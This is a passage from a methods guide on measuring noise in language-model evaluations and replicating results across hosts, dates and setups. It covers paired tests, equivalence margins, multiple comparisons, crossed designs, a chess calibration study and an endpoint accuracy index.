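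Users of commercial endpoints generally can't turn on batch invariance, and many can't set the temperature. Suzuki, whose employer sells a deterministic system, also sent his prompts to seven commercial models through two routes each. Eight of these 14 deployments rejected temperature 0, and the setting has no effect on Google's four. Twelve of the 14 gave inconsistent verdicts on at least one prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0, and its text varied on 31 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's service but on two through Amazon Bedrock. In *Same Prompt, Different Answer* (2026), Rover and colleagues report that hosted models at temperature 0 reproduced their output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models on local machines.

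The numerical effect persists at higher temperatures, because shifts in token probabilities also affect randomly sampled text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these probabilities directly and found that they shift noticeably when they lie between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly at all near 0 or 1.

### Running the evaluation against itself

The simplest way to measure chance variation is to repeat the unchanged evaluation at the same endpoint, which engineers call an A/A test. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on 150 school math problems ten times through one host at temperature 0.7. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 10 differed by at least three points, so a rule that treats a difference of three points or more as real would have raised a false alarm in 22% of comparisons. A test that compared the runs problem by problem raised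 no false alarms. At temperature 0, the scores of five runs differed by at most 0.67 points, or one problem.

Adding more questions to a test doesn't eliminate run-to-run variation. In *MemCode* (2026), scores from six runs of a 1,540-question test at temperature 0 spanned 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions. A language model graded the answers, and inconsistent grading probably accounts for part of the spread.

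The repeats should cover more than one day. In Suzuki's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in all five runs on each day, but one or two verdicts changed between days. An A/A test on a single day would have missed this variation.

The evaluator can then estimate the variation by item. If each of n items receives K answers and p_i is the share of correct answers to item i, the average variance of a single answer is:

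σ² = (1/n) × Σ p_i(1 − p_i) × K/(K − 1)

The typical chance error in one run's score, called its standard error, is √(σ²/n), where n is the number of items and σ² is the run-to-run variance of an item's score, averaged over all items. An item that the model always gets right has a variance of zero, and one that it gets right in four runs out of five has an estimated variance of 0.2. If σ² is 0.05 over 500 items, the standard error is 1.0 point for one run and 1.4 points for the difference between two runs. Two such runs will have different results on about 2σ², or 10%, of the items even though nothing has changed.

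She can also estimate the variation from the spread of the overall scores across runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that this estimate is much less precise than the item-based one. With 100 items and five runs, its variance is about 500 times as large. The run-based estimate is still useful because the item formula assumes that chance affects each item separately. If the overall scores vary far more than the formula predicts, something has probably affected whole runs, such as a faulty server or a change of settings.

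Repeated answers also make the final comparison more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance in item difficulty + σ²/K) / n

Repeating each item reduces only the variation in the model's answers, not the variation in difficulty between items. When two runs use the same items, most of the variation in difficulty cancels out, and Wang found that answer variation is usually the larger part of what remains. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing the same items and averaging repeated answers lowered the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between two and four. Repeated answers to one item are not independent items, so their average counts as a single observation.

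Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under test. In his example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across questions. Its expected score is 66.7% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0.

### Comparing the same items in pairs

Suppose 500 items give 80.0% at host A and 76.8% at host B. The results, which are invented, break down as follows:

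| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 367 | 33 | 400 |
| A wrong | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| Total | 384 | 116 | 500 |

The unpaired method treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of items. The standard error of the difference is √(0.800 × 0.200/500 + 0.768 × 0.232/500), or 2.6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.1 points, so the 95% interval for the 3.2-point difference is −1.9 to 8.3. The interval includes zero, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

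The paired method subtracts B's result from A's on each item. The difference is 0 on 450 items, +1 on 33 and −1 on 17, for a mean of 3.2 points. The standard error of the mean is √((0.10 − 0.032²)/500), or 1.4 points, so the interval is 3.2 ± 2.8 points, or 0.4 to 6.0, which now excludes zero. The unpaired method used the same data but counted variation in item difficulty as uncertainty, even though both hosts ran the same items.

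Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact version of McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which the runs disagree. If the hosts are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 33 to 17, in either direction, is 3.3%. Counting only one direction would halve that figure. They do so because they are looking for losses, but both directions usually matter in a test of transfer.

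The number of items on which two runs disagree is, by itself, weak evidence of a change in accuracy. In experiments with Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 items, an unchanged rerun altered the result on 1.3% of items, and changing the hardware or serving software altered up to 2.8%, with no significant loss of accuracy. One 8-bit version disagreed with the original on 8.7% of items but lost no accuracy, because the gains and losses balanced out. A version with an 8-bit cache disagreed on 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain.

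Even a clear paired result from one run at each host shows only that those two runs differed. An hour-long fault at host B would produce the same result, so the evaluator should repeat both runs at other times before attributing the difference to the host.

### Related items

These calculations assume that items are independent, but in many tests they are not. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may translate each question into ten languages. When Miller treated related items as clusters, the standard error of Anthropic models' scores rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on the reading test DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on the multilingual math test MGSM.

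For a paired comparison, with d_i as the difference on item i and d̄ as the average difference, the clustered standard error is:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters of (Σ over items in the cluster of (d_i − d̄))² )

If the items in a cluster tend to change in the same direction, their deviations add up before squaring and the error grows. Suppose the 500 items above were 100 requests in five phrasings each, and all five phrasings always changed together. There would be only 100 independent observations, and the interval would widen from ±2.8 to ±6.2 points. The apparent difference between the hosts would no longer be distinguishable from chance.

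Resampling gives a similar answer without the formula. The evaluator draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, recalculates the difference, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions and their paraphrases, and also tests one model against itself. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual intervals are unreliable below a few hundred data points, and recommends a Bayesian model for clustered questions.

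### Showing that two results are the same

When a very small test finds no significant difference between two hosts, that is only weak evidence that they perform the same, because such a test would rarely detect a difference. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None set a numerical margin for equivalence in advance. Singh also gathered 1,707 comparisons from an older and a newer collection of public records. With a margin of two points, about 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones were inconclusive, showing neither a difference nor equivalence.

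Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the results differ until the data show otherwise. The evaluator first chooses a margin m, then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the data rule out a difference of +m or more, and the other whether they rule out −m or less. The results count as equivalent only if the data rule out both, which is the same as the 90% confidence interval lying entirely between −m and +m. In the example, the interval runs from 0.9 to 5.5 points, so the hosts' results do not count as equivalent with a margin of two points.

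A difference can be real but small enough to ignore. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles. Four models showed a detectable difference, of at most 4.8 points, but all 12 were equivalent within the chosen margin of 10 points. Evaluators have to base the margin on the decision that depends on the result, because a 10-point margin would be useless to a deployer whose model passes a safety threshold by one point.

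If there is no true difference and the runs disagree on a share d of the items, an 80% chance of passing requires about this many independent items:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / m²

The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5% significance level of each test, and 1.282 allows each test to fail 10% of the time, since both have to succeed in 80% of cases. With 10% disagreement and a margin of two percentage points, n = 8.56 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or about 2,140. Singh's formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282 and gives 1,546, but with that many items both tests would succeed only about 60% of the time. His published sample sizes therefore need to be about 39% larger.

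| Disagreement | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,280 | 1,070 | 480 |
| 10% | 8,560 | 2,140 | 950 |
| 20% | 17,130 | 4,280 | 1,900 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. With 500 items and 10% disagreement, the 90% interval extends 2.3 points to each side, so even identical scores would not show that the hosts differ by less than two points. A small true difference also raises the number of items needed. If the hosts differ by one point, the evaluator needs about 6,200 items to show that they differ by less than two.

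The A/A test gives a first estimate of d, but switching to another host may add more disagreement. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) applied a two-point margin to 1,037 law-school admission questions but not to an official 77-question test, which was too small. By the formula above, even 1,037 questions are enough for that margin only if the runs disagree on less than about 5% of them.

Repeated answers can make up for a shortage of items. If all the disagreement comes from chance, averaging five answers per item at each host cuts the variance to a fifth, so about 430 items would be enough instead of 2,140. The number of requests stays about the same, but the evaluator has fewer questions to write.

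### Testing many endpoints

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm once in 20 comparisons, on average, when nothing differs. Across 20 hosts with independent results, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A panel of test questions run daily would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 hosts, each host's p-value must be no higher than 0.25% to count as significant. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Host B's p-value of 3.3% would be significant if B were the only host tested, but not if it were the smallest of 20.

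Testing one host on many benchmarks raises the same issue. Kübler and colleagues combine benchmarks in three ways. They pool all the items, look for the largest drop relative to its noise, and merge the benchmarks' p-values by Fisher's method. If an evaluator reports a drop whenever any of the three tests is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is at most 15%.

To claim that 20 hosts are all equivalent, an evaluator needs every one to pass its equivalence test. This requires no correction for multiple testing, but if each host independently has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all 20 pass is only about 1%. The evaluator should either use many more items per host or report which hosts passed after a correction such as Holm's.

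### Rare behaviours

Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one of every 1,000 answers. A test of 500 independent requests has a 39% chance of producing at least one such answer. If the behaviour never appears in n requests, the 95% upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/n. In some of Suzuki's deployments, no verdicts changed on 70 prompts, which is compatible with changes on up to 4.2% of such prompts. To show that a rate is below one in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 requests without a case.

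To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.1% at one host from 0.2% at another, an evaluator needs about 23,500 requests to each. With an ordinary equivalence margin of two percentage points, a host could pass even if the rate there had risen from 0.1% to 1.5%, making the behaviour 15 times as common. For rare behaviours, the margin should be a ratio or a small fraction of a percentage point.

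If the behaviour depends on the prompt, sending 30 prompts 100 times each provides less information than sending 3,000 different prompts once, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. A better way to reduce the number of requests is to choose prompts on which the result is likely to vary. Kübler and colleagues found that 5,604 of the 12,032 questions in the benchmark MMLU-Pro had the same result in all ten trial runs. Removing those questions left 1,662 of the 1,864 disagreements between the original model and the version with an 8-bit cache. A test on selected prompts can reveal a difference between hosts with fewer requests, but it no longer estimates how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

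## Designing a matched-protocol replication

When a paired test shows that two runs gave different results, the cause could still be the host, the time of the run, a setting or the scoring script. A matched-protocol replication narrows down the cause by repeating the run with the instrument and configuration kept as similar as possible, varying only the host, the date or the model. It has to collect new answers, because rescoring old ones would test only the scoring.

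### The claim and its baseline

The evaluator first expresses the claim as a quantity. In the fraud test, "the instruction makes the model refuse more often" becomes the refusal rate with the instruction minus the rate without it, over the same 500 requests. She also decides whether to test the direction of this effect or its size. Testing its size requires an equivalence margin. She then chooses one thing to vary.

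| What varies | What stays the same | What a difference can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Named weights, period, instrument, configuration | The serving stacks differ, or one host runs other weights |
| Date | Host, model name, instrument, configuration | A serving change or, under an alias, new weights |
| Model | Period, instrument, host where possible | The models differ, or the same settings affect them differently |

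Testing the instruction's effect at a second host takes four groups of requests, with and without the instruction at each host. Reusing an old baseline saves money, but the runs being compared then differ in date as well as in the instruction. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, measured how often 20 models mistake a user's closing comment for part of the text they are editing. For most models, they added one condition well after the main run. Among the 18 models with complete records, the median gap between this condition and its baseline was 38 days. Four models had gone from a dated name to an alias in the meantime, and two others had no baseline records, so a serving change could have contributed to the effect in six models. It can't explain the whole effect, because the three largest increases, of 33 to 37 percentage points,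 came from models tested under both conditions on the same day. Panthi and colleagues now consider same-period baselines and pinned model names required for late additions.

If a language model grades the answers, it is usually a hosted model too, and its vendor may have updated it without the evaluator noticing. One remedy is to keep the old answers and have one grader score them together with the new ones. The replication also has to use the same items as the original evaluation. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, so a fair comparison with those scores would use the same 477.

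### Fixing the rules in advance

Before sending the first scored request, the evaluator fixes the prompts, settings, items, scoring code, sample size and decision rule, and stores a timestamped copy. For the fraud test, the rule could be that the effect's direction transfers if its 95% interval at the new host lies above zero, reverses if the interval lies below zero, and remains unresolved otherwise. Without the "unresolved" option, a run too small to determine the direction would have to count as a success or a failure.

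Evaluators often adjust their prompts until they get a clear result on the model at hand. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a full procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that nobody could have tuned the procedure to that model. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect to find. Models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, and compared the calories in 100 pairs of food diaries in which the later day was lower about half the time. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

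The diary result is hard to distinguish from chance. A false effect in that test meant choosing the later day at least 53% of the time, and 100 coin flips would come up at least 53% heads in about 31% of trials. Coin flips would therefore fail to repeat a false effect 69% of the time, close to the observed 73%. The case for freezing the procedure doesn't depend on this figure, because researchers can't tune prompts on a model that doesn't exist yet.

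Thomas and colleagues also provide a template for specifying the rule that selects the next model, the exact formula for the result, the definition of a valid answer and the failure rate above which the evaluator abandons a model. In their own study, they retried each invalid answer once before dropping it, and abandoned a model if more than half its answers were invalid.

Researchers can still change a frozen plan if they make the change visible. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) records its plan in public, dated entries in a code repository. When a provider rejected the temperature setting, the researchers added an amendment before the affected runs began. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the script compares the model name in every response with the planned name and stops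 if they differ.

### Interleaving the arms

If host A is tested on Monday morning and host B on Saturday night, the comparison can't separate the effect of the host from the effect of time. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one physics problem to a fixed GPT-4o snapshot ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.63 points out of 1, with no long-term trend. But daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, and together moved the expected score by up to 0.14 points. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that hosts economise when demand is high. One problem and one model aren't enough to establish how common such rhythms are, but alternating requests between the hosts protects the comparison from them with almost no extra effort.

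The order of runs within each session also matters. Suppose scores at both hosts fall steadily during a session, from 80 to 79, 78 and 77. In the order A-A-B-B, host A averages 79.5 and host B 77.5, although the hosts are equally good. In the order A-B-B-A, both average 78.5. An evaluator can split the items into small blocks, alternate between A-B-B-A and B-A-A-B from one block to the next, and spread the blocks over several days and times of day.

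Even a short gap between arms leaves some doubt about drift. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) ran its arms one after another, less than an hour apart. It found no sign of drift over longer periods but could not rule drift out, and it suggests a rerun in reverse order. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) kept each request's place in the schedule independent of its arm, then compared the first and second halves of the run. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) used a block order that also balances carryover, in which one request affects the next. None of these orders helps if a host changes its service for only one arm.

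When the replication compares dates, its arms can't overlap in time. The evaluator can still run several sessions in each period, on the same weekdays and at the same hours.

### Keeping failed responses in view

How failures are treated can matter a lot. In an invented example, host A returns 500 usable answers, 400 of them right, and host B returns 460, 380 of them right.

| Treatment of failures | Host A | Host B |
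|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| Count them as wrong | 80.0% | 76.0% |

How a replication scores failed requests can change which host looks better. A deployer whose users would see the errors should count them as wrong answers. Someone studying the model's weights would rather retry the failed requests and report how many still fail. In its comparison of hosts, Epoch AI retried each request up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. For its public benchmark scores, it normally makes sure no errors remain.

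Scripts can also record failed replies as answers. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) had six models play a game in which one copy of a model identifies a paragraph by asking another copy yes-or-no questions. His script was supposed to reject replies that had reached the token limit, but it recognised only Anthropic's label for them, "max_tokens", and missed Google's, which was in capitals. It therefore treated fragments of unfinished reasoning as moves, and Gemini 3.8 Flash appeared to lose all eight of the largest games. After Potash corrected the script and repeated the games at a lower reasoning effort, Gemini won six of the eight.

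Failures also cluster on particular items. Moonshot's service refused Potash's largest prompts because of three paragraphs out of 1,024, about Taiwanese warships, a purged Chinese intellectual and a Hong Kong activist. If one arm leaves out such items, its remaining set is easier or less sensitive than the other arm's. A simple precaution is to repeat the comparison using only items that both arms completed. Similarly, when 27 of 1,500 requests to one model ended in endless reasoning, Panthi and colleagues reran those requests at a higher temperature, then checked that dropping all 27 left the direction and significance of every comparison unchanged.

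### Identical settings and equivalent settings

In literal matching, an evaluator sends the same request to both endpoints. In functional matching, she changes the request where necessary so that the models work under equivalent conditions. Literal matching is the natural choice for comparing the same weights at two hosts, because she wants to detect differences such as a host ignoring a setting. When the models differ, the same request can have different effects or fail.

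Of the six vendors in Potash's study, Anthropic offered reasoning levels from low to max, Google offered three levels, Z.ai offered an on-off switch, and Moonshot offered no control. Three of the six models rejected or ignored the temperature setting. A Gemini 3 request that specified only the older numerical reasoning budget received the default reasoning level and no error message, so a replication that copied settings exactly could fail to match the protocol without the researcher noticing.

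The same effort level name can mean different things at different vendors. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) points out that the levels come from different mechanisms, which vendors don't always fully disclose. Their effects also differ. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), models judged whether proofs were acceptable. Switching Gemini 3.1 Pro from its default to high effort raised its average reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens, but its agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84%. Raising gpt-oss-120b from minimal to its highest effort increased agreement from 72% to 84%. The measured gap between these models would therefore be different at low effort than at high effort.

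Another option is to give every model the same token budget, but a budget has no effect on a model that never reaches it. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models at medium effort used only 7% to 20% of their reasoning budgets, and raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added 0.5 to 2.1 points of accuracy. A tight budget affects models unequally. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) applied limits from 1,000 tokens upwards to answers that six models had already written. Accuracy fell at very different rates, and models with shorter reasoning generally lost less.

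Potash instead ran each model at its own highest effort and treated token count as an outcome. Reasoning length varied by a factor of 4.5 across models and had little relation to success. He made an exception for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which he ran at medium because at high effort it spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens on a single call and ran out of room for its answer. This method lets evaluators compare products as vendors intend them to be used, but they can't separate the effects of the weights from those of the settings.

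| What to match | What is equal | Main weakness | Suitable claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal request | Every character and setting | Settings may be rejected, ignored or read differently | Same weights at another host or date |
| Token budget | Maximum length | May not bind, or favours concise models | Performance at a fixed cost or delay |
| Recommended setup | Each model runs as its vendor advises | Settings and model vary together | Choice between products |

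The evaluator should choose one of these as the main comparison before seeing results, and can run another as a check. If both show a difference in the same direction, the conclusion depends less on which one she chose. She also needs to check how many tokens each model actually used, since the requested budget or effort level is a poor guide to that number.

### Joshi's hidden-piece chess study

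Joshi's experiments with Regent Chess show how much can depend on these choices. In this chess variant, which he designed, each player has one royal piece and loses if the opponent captures it. The king starts as the royal piece, but from her fourth turn a player can secretly transfer the role to any of her other pieces, and she can do so again 15 moves after each transfer. The language model sees the board and all the moves but not the location of the opponent's royal piece. On every turn it chooses a move and gives probabilities for where that piece might be. The opponent is always the same rule-based program, and the game software records the true location of its royal piece.

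In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 80 games. The model made 62 captures in which it had given its target at least a 50% chance of being the royal piece, and it was right in one of them.

In his follow-up study, Joshi used a broader score that covers every square the model names, except during the opening moves, when the role has barely had time to change hands:

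score = average of (p − y)² − average of (1/N − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gives a square, y is 1 if the royal piece is there and 0 if it isn't, and N is the number of opposing pieces left. The second average is the error of a player who considers all the pieces equally likely to be the royal one. A positive score means the model did worse than blind guessing. With ten pieces left, a 70% probability on a wrong square adds 0.49 − 0.01 = 0.48, while the same probability on the right square adds 0.09 − 0.81 = −0.72. Overall scores are much closer to zero because they average over many squares with low probabilities.

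One weakness of the score is that the model chooses which squares to name and can put the rest of its probability on "other". Joshi tried asking for a probability for every piece instead. In 334 positions from the earlier part of the game, the share of usable answers fell from 90.4% to 24.6%, mostly because the model listed pieces that were no longer there or left some out. He kept the original format and based his conclusions on the sign of the score rather than its size.

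Joshi played 100 new games with the original instrument and configuration. The score was +0.0530 (95% interval 0.0329 to 0.0714), compared with +0.0696 in the larger of the original batches, which had 60 games. The model again did worse than guessing, so the original finding was not a fluke. The replication doesn't show whether the finding holds for another model or another way of asking.

It also leaves the effect of the date unresolved. The new score was 0.0166 lower than the old one, but the interval for this change runs from −0.0483 to +0.0157. The deficit could have shrunk by more than two thirds or grown by almost a quarter. More new games would narrow the interval only a little, because the original batch will always have 60 games. The share of usable answers also fell, from 82.3% to 72.1%. The drop was within the 15-point band that Joshi had set in advance, and its cause is unknown.

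**Sensitivity to the setup**

On the same day, Joshi played another 100 games with the same model name, opponent and output limit, but with a rebuilt setup that differed in six ways.

| Component | Original setup | Rebuilt setup |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | OpenAI-compatible endpoint | Google's own interface |
| Questions | Move and probabilities in one call | Two separate calls |
| Description of the model's own side | Extra clarification | Default wording |
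| Reasoning setting | None | Medium |
| Temperature and top-p | Sent | Not sent |
| Rules document | Older revision | Newer revision with the same rules |

The score fell to +0.0101, with an interval (−0.0036 to 0.0234) that includes zero. The setups differed by 0.0429 (0.0182 to 0.0667), about four fifths of the deficit under the original setup.

Since all six components changed together, nobody can tell which of them mattered. The reasoning setting and the separation of the two questions are both obvious candidates. The two arms also ran one after the other, so a brief serving change could have contributed. And each setup excluded its own unusable answers, so the two scores don't cover exactly the same kinds of positions.

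Another run of the rebuilt setup, with 150 games, gave +0.0242, and this time the interval excluded zero. Under Joshi's decision rule, the earlier run was "unresolved" and this one agreed with the original finding, but their intervals overlap. Different labels alone don't show that two results differ, so an evaluator who wants to claim a difference has to test it directly.

**Persistence: does the finding hold for later models?** Joshi used the rebuilt setup for all the models in the next comparison.

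| Model | Output limit (tokens) | Games | Score (95% interval) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4,096 | 150 | +0.0242 (0.0108 to 0.0363) | Planned |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 16,384 | 150 | +0.0262 (0.0133 to 0.0384) | Planned |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4,096 | 150 | −0.0131 (−0.0155 to −0.0108) | Planned |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16,384 | 150 | −0.0104 (−0.0130 to −0.0079) | Finished before the decision rule existed |
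| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4,096 | 75 | −0.0136 (−0.0183 to −0.0091) | Exploratory |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16,384 | 75 | −0.0126 (−0.0162 to −0.0090) | Exploratory |
| GPT-5.6 | 16,384 | 75 | −0.0069 (−0.0106 to −0.0032) | Planned separately |

Gemini 3.7 Flash did better than guessing, reversing the original result. The strongest evidence comes from the two planned runs with the 4,096-token limit, because Joshi interleaved them. High-confidence captures changed in the same way, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite right in 8 of 120 under this limit and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 65 of 106. The original finding therefore can't safely be applied to the newer model, at least under the rebuilt setup.

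The comparison can't show that the newer release caused the improvement, because Flash and Flash-Lite are different product tiers, so release and tier changed together. It also can't show how much better the newer model is, because the models named different numbers of squares per turn, about 8.4 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 4.5 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A second score, which penalises leaving out the royal piece's true location, points in the same direction, although its interval for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at the smaller output limit includes zero. We can learn little about the effect of the output limit from the first four runs, because no answer about the hidden piece reached it. A limit of 4,096 tokens did cut off 24.3% of such answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the sign stayed negative.

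The Gemini 3.8 runs are exploratory because Joshi halved their size partway through, after looking only at cost, running time and technical problems. GPT-5.6, his only model from another vendor, received the same questions through OpenAI's interface at high reasoning effort, so its setup was functionally equivalent to that of the Gemini runs but not identical. Its advantage over guessing disappeared when Joshi counted only positions from the 14th half-move onwards. The reversal therefore isn't limited to Google's models, but one model gives little reason to expect it from other vendors.

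### A crossed design

Joshi never ran the later models with the original setup. Gemini 3.7 Flash might do worse than guessing there too, in which case the finding would depend on the combination of model and setup. A crossed design can test this, because it includes every combination of the factors. With two setups, two models and two periods, it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arms:

| | Original setup, older model | Original setup, newer model | Rebuilt setup, older model | Rebuilt setup, newer model |
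|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 100 games | 100 games | 100 games | 100 games |
| Period 2 | 100 games | 100 games | 100 games | 100 games |

The total is 800 games, fewer than the 1,025 that Joshi played for the comparisons above. The evaluator interleaves the four arms within each period. The two models should belong to the same product tier, or the design will again confound tier with release. She also has to plan the second period while the older model is still available, since she can't add arms to a past date.

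The estimated effect of the setup is the difference between the average of the four arms that use the original setup and the average of the other four. The effects of model and period are estimated the same way, so every game contributes to all three estimates. If every arm were as noisy as Joshi's 100-game replication, which had a margin of error of about ±0.019, each effect would have a margin of ±0.014. A period effect of 0.0166, the size of Joshi's unresolved estimate, would then be detectable about two times in three, provided it was the same in all the arms. Comparing the older model's two periods under the original setup alone would give a margin of ±0.027.

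The design also reveals interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) tested three models with three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, on 100 programming tasks. In six of nine comparisons, changing the harness reversed the order of two models. Models using the same harness differed by only 2.5 to 5 points, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. *MedicalHarness* (2026) addresses this by running every model with every harness several times, then estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from the model, the harness, their interaction and differences between repeated runs.

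Interactions, such as a difference between the setup's effects on the two models, are harder to measure than overall effects. In the 800-game design, the margin for that difference would be ±0.027, and reducing it to ±0.014 would take 3,200 games. Two periods can show that the service behaved differently between them, but they provide only one comparison over time, however many games each contains. Estimating how much the service usually changes requires more periods.

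Finding out which of the six components mattered would take a separate experiment on one model in one period. Six components with two versions each have 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A fractional factorial design tests only eight of them, with each component's old version in four arms and its new version in the other four. At 100 games per arm, this again takes 800 games. The design can't distinguish the effect of one component from certain interactions between others, so the evaluator should confirm any apparent effect by changing that component alone in a further run.

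## Repeating an evaluation at another host of the same weights

The simplest matched-protocol replication changes only the host. When two hosts of an open-weight model give different results, a reference deployment helps the evaluator judge which host's version is closer to the published model.

### Setting up the comparison

To set up the reference, the evaluator downloads a fixed revision of the weights, serves them with the software and precision the vendor recommends, and saves the launch command. For one of the references in *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and hosts, served the open model GLM-5.3 on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs with version 0.5.18 of the SGLang engine, using 8-bit weights and an 8-bit cache. Such a reference shows how the model performs when served as recommended, and the recommended precision may be lower than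 the highest possible.

The reference copy can also be faulty. vLLM described a copy of Kimi K2 that lost most of its tool calls, and Artificial Analysis had to add a separate parser fix to its copy of Meta's Muse Spark Open. The evaluator should therefore check her copy against the vendor's published scores or the vendor's own endpoint, and run the suite on it at least twice to measure chance variation.

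An evaluator who reaches the other hosts through a router has to restrict each request to the chosen host. The test script in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* does this on OpenRouter by adding a "provider" setting to each request, whose "only" list contains the chosen host. If that host is down, the request fails and the script can retry it later. For hosts with several endpoints, OpenRouter also accepts narrower names such as "targon/fp8", which specifies a host and a precision. She should still save the name of the host that answered each request.

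She then sends the same suite to every endpoint in interleaved blocks and compares scores, token counts and failures. When Artificial Analysis (2026) compared hosts of three open models, endpoints that scored below the reference generally produced fewer tokens, and the worst produced about half as many. If many of the short answers were cut off for length, the likely cause is an output limit. If they ended normally, the host may be applying less reasoning effort than she requested.

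An endpoint can score close to the reference on accuracy and still fail many requests. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* reports that one endpoint of the host Baseten reached 98% of the reference's accuracy but failed 18.9% of requests in separate speed and reliability tests.

### Why a larger sample does not correct for routing

Without a fixed host, a score is an average over whichever hosts the router used. Suppose host A answers 80% of items correctly and host B 70%. On Monday an evaluator runs her baseline, and the router sends 90% of the requests to A. On Tuesday she tests a new prompt that has no effect, but A has an outage for much of the day and receives only 20% of the requests. Her expected score falls from 79% to 72%.

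The 95% interval for the apparent loss is 7.0 ± 5.3 points with 500 requests a day and 7.0 ± 0.5 points with 50,000. The larger sample makes the evaluator more confident in a false conclusion, because it reduces random error but not the error caused by the difference between hosts.

OpenRouter's choice of host depends on prices and recent outages, so the mixture of hosts can change between runs. The choice can also depend on the item. If only host A accepts very long requests, A receives all the long items, and the two hosts' scores will differ even if they serve the model equally well. If the evaluator records which host served each request, they can later compare the two runs on a single host, but only if both runs sent enough of the same items there.

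### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis introduced its Endpoint Accuracy Index in August 2026 and released version 1.1 in November. The index compares hosted endpoints with a reference deployment on three tests, each using a selection of items that favours harder ones.

| Test | Task | Items | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4-500 | Calling tools correctly, or recognising that no tool is needed | 500 | 3 |
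| HLE-250 | Difficult academic questions | 250 | 10 |
| AA-LCR-25 | Questions about roughly 100,000 tokens of documents | 25 | 25 (10 before v1.1) |

For each test, Artificial Analysis divides the endpoint's accuracy by the reference's, then averages the three ratios:

index = (100% / 3) × (b/b₀ + h/h₀ + l/l₀)

Here b, h and l are the endpoint's scores on the three tests in the table, and b₀, h₀ and l₀ are the reference's. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 22% on tool calling, while the reference scored 37%. If such a host matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be 86%, which understates the tool-calling fault.

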